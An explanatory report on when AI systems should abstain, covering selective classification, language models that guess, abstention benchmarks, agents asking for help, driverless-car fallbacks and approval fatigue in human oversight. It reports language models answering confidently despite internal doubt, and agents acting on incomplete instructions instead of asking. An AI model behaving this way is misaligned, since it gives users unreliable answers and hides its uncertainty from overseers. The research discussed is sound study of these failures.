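selective risk = P(the answer is wrong | the system answers)

A stricter threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers risk. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, and the designer chooses an acceptable point on it. The table lists coverage and risk for the 20 known and 20 unknown photographs used earlier to calculate AUROC, and for the version with 2,000 known photographs.

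| Lowest probability answered | Coverage, 20 known | Risk, 20 known | Coverage, 2,000 known | Risk, 2,000 known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 14% | 60% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 57.5% | 26% | 84% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 39% | 95% | 0.6% |
| No threshold | 100% | 50% | 100% | 1% |

The classifier and thresholds are the same in both versions, but the risk differs greatly because the share of unknown photographs is different. If the team had tested only known photographs, the risk would have been zero in every row, and the team might have concluded that it needed no threshold.

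*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends setting thresholds on a large validation set, leaving a margin for sampling error, and using statistical tests to check whether live inputs have changed. The tests may reveal a new category if it is common, but a larger validation set doesn't help with a category that is missing from it.

An abstention threshold that works in one setting can fail in another. *VX-One* (2026), which describes a system for sorting possible network attacks, found no threshold that worked across its tests. When the researchers withheld one family of attacks from training, the system almost never abstained under a fixed threshold on the highest probability and mostly treated the unfamiliar attacks as harmless.

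### Adjusting for the share of unknown inputs

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for a mixture of known and unknown inputs. The system should reject an input x if

r(x) + (u - v) · π/(1 - π) · g(x) > d

Here r(x) is the chance that the answer is wrong if the input is known, and π is the share of inputs that are unknown. The ratio g(x) is how many times more likely x is among unknown inputs than known ones. The loss is u for answering an unknown input, v for rejecting an unknown input and d for rejecting a known one. If π is zero, the middle term disappears, leaving Chow's rule.

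Suppose u is 1, and v and d are both 0.1. The table shows how high the top probability must be before the system should answer.

| Share of unknown inputs | Input equally likely to be from either group (g = 1) | Input 20 times more likely among unknowns (g = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.3% | 90.3% | 95.4% |
| 1% | 90.9% | Always reject |
| 5% | 94.7% | Always reject |
| 10% | 100% | Always reject |

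If g is 20 for the tractor picture, the system should still answer "cat" when 0.3% of inputs are unknown, but reject the picture when 1% are. Designers can estimate π, the share of inputs that are unknown, by applying the Good-Turing method to a log. Estimating g is harder because it requires knowing what unknown inputs look like, so designers use a novelty score instead.

Franc and colleagues also cover designers who don't know π. These designers can set limits instead, for example by requiring the system to accept at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of unknown ones. In a test on artificial data with these limits, a rule that combined a novelty score with the chance of a wrong label had an error rate of 13.3% on the known inputs it accepted. Two rules that used a single score had error rates of 14.3% and 15.7%, and a third could not meet the limits. Checking the 20% limit still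 requires examples of unknown inputs.

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* that using the highest softmax probability instead of this rule can lead to arbitrarily poor decisions when a class is missing from training. Suppose one picture has a 60% chance of showing a cat, 20% a dog and 20% a horse, while another has a 19% chance of showing a cat, 0.5% a dog, 0.5% a horse and 80% something else. A classifier trained only on the three animals leaves out the 80% and rescales the rest, so it gives "cat" 60% for the first picture and 95% for the second. With a threshold of 90%, the system rejects the first picture, although it certainly shows a known animal, and accepts the second, which probably shows something else.

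Wrong rejections matter as well. Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, distinguish three errors: accepting an unknown input, rejecting a known one, and giving a known one the wrong label. Their method estimates the risk of each error the system's decision could involve, then weights those risks using validation data. They scored the method on how well it ranked wrong decisions ahead of correct ones, where 0 is a random order and 1 is a perfect one. On one face recognition test, it scored 0.44 with equal weights and 0.83 with tuned weights.

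In a set of questions from Yahoo Answers, nearly all the errors were rejections of known topics, and tuning made the score worse than guessing at finding unknown topics that the system had accepted, with an AUROC of 20%. A designer worried about missing categories should therefore weight each error by how much harm it does, since an error that is rare in validation data will otherwise get almost no weight.

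### Why language models guess

A language model can say "I don't know" without a special output for it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers train models to guess instead, because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on average it scores better than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

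They propose stating a confidence target t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 - t). A model whose answer has probability p of being correct then expects

p - (1 - p) · t/(1 - t)

points, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% confident. This is Chow's rule with t in place of 1 - d, and it has the same weakness, because a model that is 96.5% sure of a wrong answer will still give it.

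Kalai and colleagues support their account of training with an argument about incentives and the survey of benchmarks, but they did not train the same model under both scoring systems. In Kim and Jung's tests, changing the penalty stated in the prompt had little effect. That result doesn't refute the proposal, because developers could also use such penalties in training.

### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about training. It combines 20 datasets into a test of more than 35,000 questions. A model should abstain if nobody knows the answer, the question has a false premise, the answer may have changed since training, the answer depends on opinion, or the context or the user's intention is unclear. For example, a user might give a drug's dose per kilogram and ask how much to give a dog, without giving the dog's weight.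 The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

A small language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall for the 20 models ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall.

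Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They abstained less even in mathematics, where they were better at solving answerable problems. In another series, whose developers released a model after each stage of training, abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Both results fit Kalai and colleagues' argument, but they don't show that scoring was the only cause.

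The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working on a problem and then gave a definite answer. When the judge read the reasoning as well as the answer, it found more signs of uncertainty but also counted more abstentions on answerable questions. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall with few extra abstentions on those questions, so it is an easy first step.

### Newer models and agents

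These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but more recent tests find the same problem. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that leading models solved most complete problems but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of those with missing information. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested systems that use both images and text, and none scored above 65% on both answerable and unanswerable questions. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) again found that reasoning models were worse at abstaining than their ordinary versions, and that they wrote at least as much in response to unanswerable questions as to answerable ones.

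Part of the difficulty is getting a model to act on signs that a problem is unsolvable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have such signs internally but fail to reflect them in their answers. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains a model to write "I don't know" in a fixed format, which software can detect without a second model to interpret the answer. An agent could then pause its tools or pass the case to a person.

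An agent can often do better by asking for the missing information. Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested this in 2025 by removing details from software tasks. Agents had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones and often didn't ask, but when they did, their results improved substantially. *ClosureBench* found that models made the opposite mistake of asking when a complete record already settled the matter. Belardinelli and colleagues note that robot planners built on language models make the same mistake.

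*Robots That Ask For Help*, a 2023 paper by Allen Ren and colleagues, gives a robot a more precise rule for when to ask for help. A language model lists several possible next actions, and the system adds "an option not listed here". Conformal prediction then removes options that are too unlikely, and the robot asks a person if more than one remains. For example, if a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and sees a metal bowl and a plastic one, it asks which to use. The extra option covers unforeseen actions, but the robot still has to recognise when none of the other options fits.

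Requests that are unanswerable because of something specific to the system are harder to test for than requests with a deleted detail. *EARS* (2026), a paper on abstention in multi-agent systems, points out that most benchmarks define what is answerable within a fixed task. They may therefore miss these system-specific cases. For example, the release agent's prompt looks complete during a freeze, so training on questions with deleted details may not teach the agent to ask whether a freeze is in effect.

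### Whether errors are inevitable

Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, argues that no amount of abstention or detection can solve the problem. Xu uses "open world" for an environment that may stop resembling past experience, which differs from the logical assumption of the same name. The argument has three steps:

1. A language model learns a mapping from inputs to outputs from a finite set of examples.
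2. Many mappings fit those examples but disagree elsewhere, and without an assumption about future cases, none is better than the others.
3. In an open world, nobody can guarantee such an assumption, so some of the model's generalisations will be wrong.

Xu borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that is fed every morning and grows more confident each time that it will be fed the next day, until the day it is slaughtered.

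One objection is that a system can always decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe one that never makes anything up, because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". They conclude that making things up is inevitable only for base models, which have been trained only to predict text. For these models, they use a Good-Turing estimate to show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a well-calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

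Xu replies that nobody wants a machine that answers only what it has memorised. A machine told that 1 + 1 = 2 and x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2. But this example doesn't support the argument, because the answer follows logically from the two statements, so a system that answers whatever is stated or derivable would get it right without generalising from experience. Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault from similar ones would be a better example, since no stated rule gives the answer.

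Xu's other, stronger reply is that a detector that decides when to abstain has also learned from finite experience, so it too will misjudge some cases. This agrees with the theorems on when a detector can learn to recognise new inputs. But the argument gives no error rate, and a system that fails once in a million cases is far more useful than one that fails once in ten.

Some other claims of inevitability depend on the definition of an error. Xu rejects a 2024 proof by Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli partly because it allows only one correct output for each input, so even "I don't know" counts as wrong. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala defines a fact as any statement that can occur in the source documents. This is a closed-world assumption, under which a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it produced a true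 statement that Wikipedia lacks.

A system that only answers questions can avoid errors by answering fewer of them, and its designer has to choose a point on the risk-coverage curve. An agent in the physical world can't always abstain, because a moving car, for example, keeps moving even if it declines to choose a path.

### What each response costs

| Response | Main cost | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
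| Reject the input | The user gets no result | Somebody else can handle the case |
| Ask a person | The person's time and a delay | The person knows more than the agent, reads the question and answers in time |
| Fall back to a safe action | Part of the task | The action is safe in a situation the designer did not foresee |
| Halt | The rest of the task | The current state is safe to stay in |

Rejecting an input usually causes the least disruption if the agent hasn't started work. If the release agent declines a request, the old version keeps running. If the agent halts halfway through an update, half the servers may have the new version and half the old one, which could be worse than running either version on all of them. Returning every server to the old version would be better, but only if the new version hasn't changed the data into a form the old one can't read. A designer should therefore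 check what halting would do at each step of a task.

The penalty for abstaining can also vary with the input. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with an input-dependent penalty c(x), so the system abstains if its highest probability is at most 1 - c(x). If the penalty for stopping a delivery robot is 0.1 in an empty corridor and 0.6 on a busy crossing, the robot should keep going in the corridor only if it is more than 90% sure of its next action, but on the crossing whenever it is more than 40% sure.

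### Stopping in traffic

Uber's braking delay left its software with no safe response in Tempe, but the delay addressed a reasonable concern, because braking hard for a hazard that isn't there can also cause a crash.

A fallback can also do harm if the software misjudges the situation. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. According to Cruise's recall notice, the car tried to pull over because its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but with a person under the car, staying still would have been safer.

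Waymo's driverless cars normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm this. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, but that a sudden rise in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road for an answer and added to the congestion.

One unfamiliar event can make a whole fleet of cars ask for help at once, so a team that plans its staffing from an average day will underestimate how long cars may wait. If ten people each answer two questions a minute and 1,000 cars ask at the same time, the last car waits 50 minutes. Each car therefore needs a fallback for when nobody answers, such as moving out of the junction before it stops.

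### Questions that nobody reads

Evidence from other software supports Doshi and colleagues' warning that people stop reading frequent requests. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the drug safety alerts from their prescribing software. Overriding an alert wasn't always a mistake, since many were irrelevant, but frequent irrelevant alerts make it easier to dismiss an important one. In a 2012 study of Android phones, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions apps requested during installation.

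A short calculation shows when asking stops being worthwhile. Suppose 2% of an agent's planned actions are harmful, each harmful action costs 100, and each question costs 1 in time and interruption. Without questions, the expected cost is 2 per action. If the agent asks about every action and people catch a share c of the harmful ones, the expected cost is

1 + 2 × (1 - c)

If people catch 90% of the harmful actions, the loss from asking is 1.2, so asking is worthwhile. If they catch only 40%, the loss is 2.2, which is worse than not asking. The two options are equally good when people catch half.

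Asking only about the riskiest actions improves this balance, but it relies on the agent's estimate of risk, which may be wrong for a missing category. Limiting what the agent can reach also helps, because fewer actions then need approval. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that confining Claude Code to approved folders and network addresses cut permission requests by 84% in its internal use. Anthropic gave "approval fatigue" as one reason for the change.

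A team can measure c by occasionally having the agent request approval for a clearly harmful action that has been disabled. If people approve 30 of 50 such requests, they catch 40%, and at the costs above the team would do better to have the agent ask less often or about fewer things.
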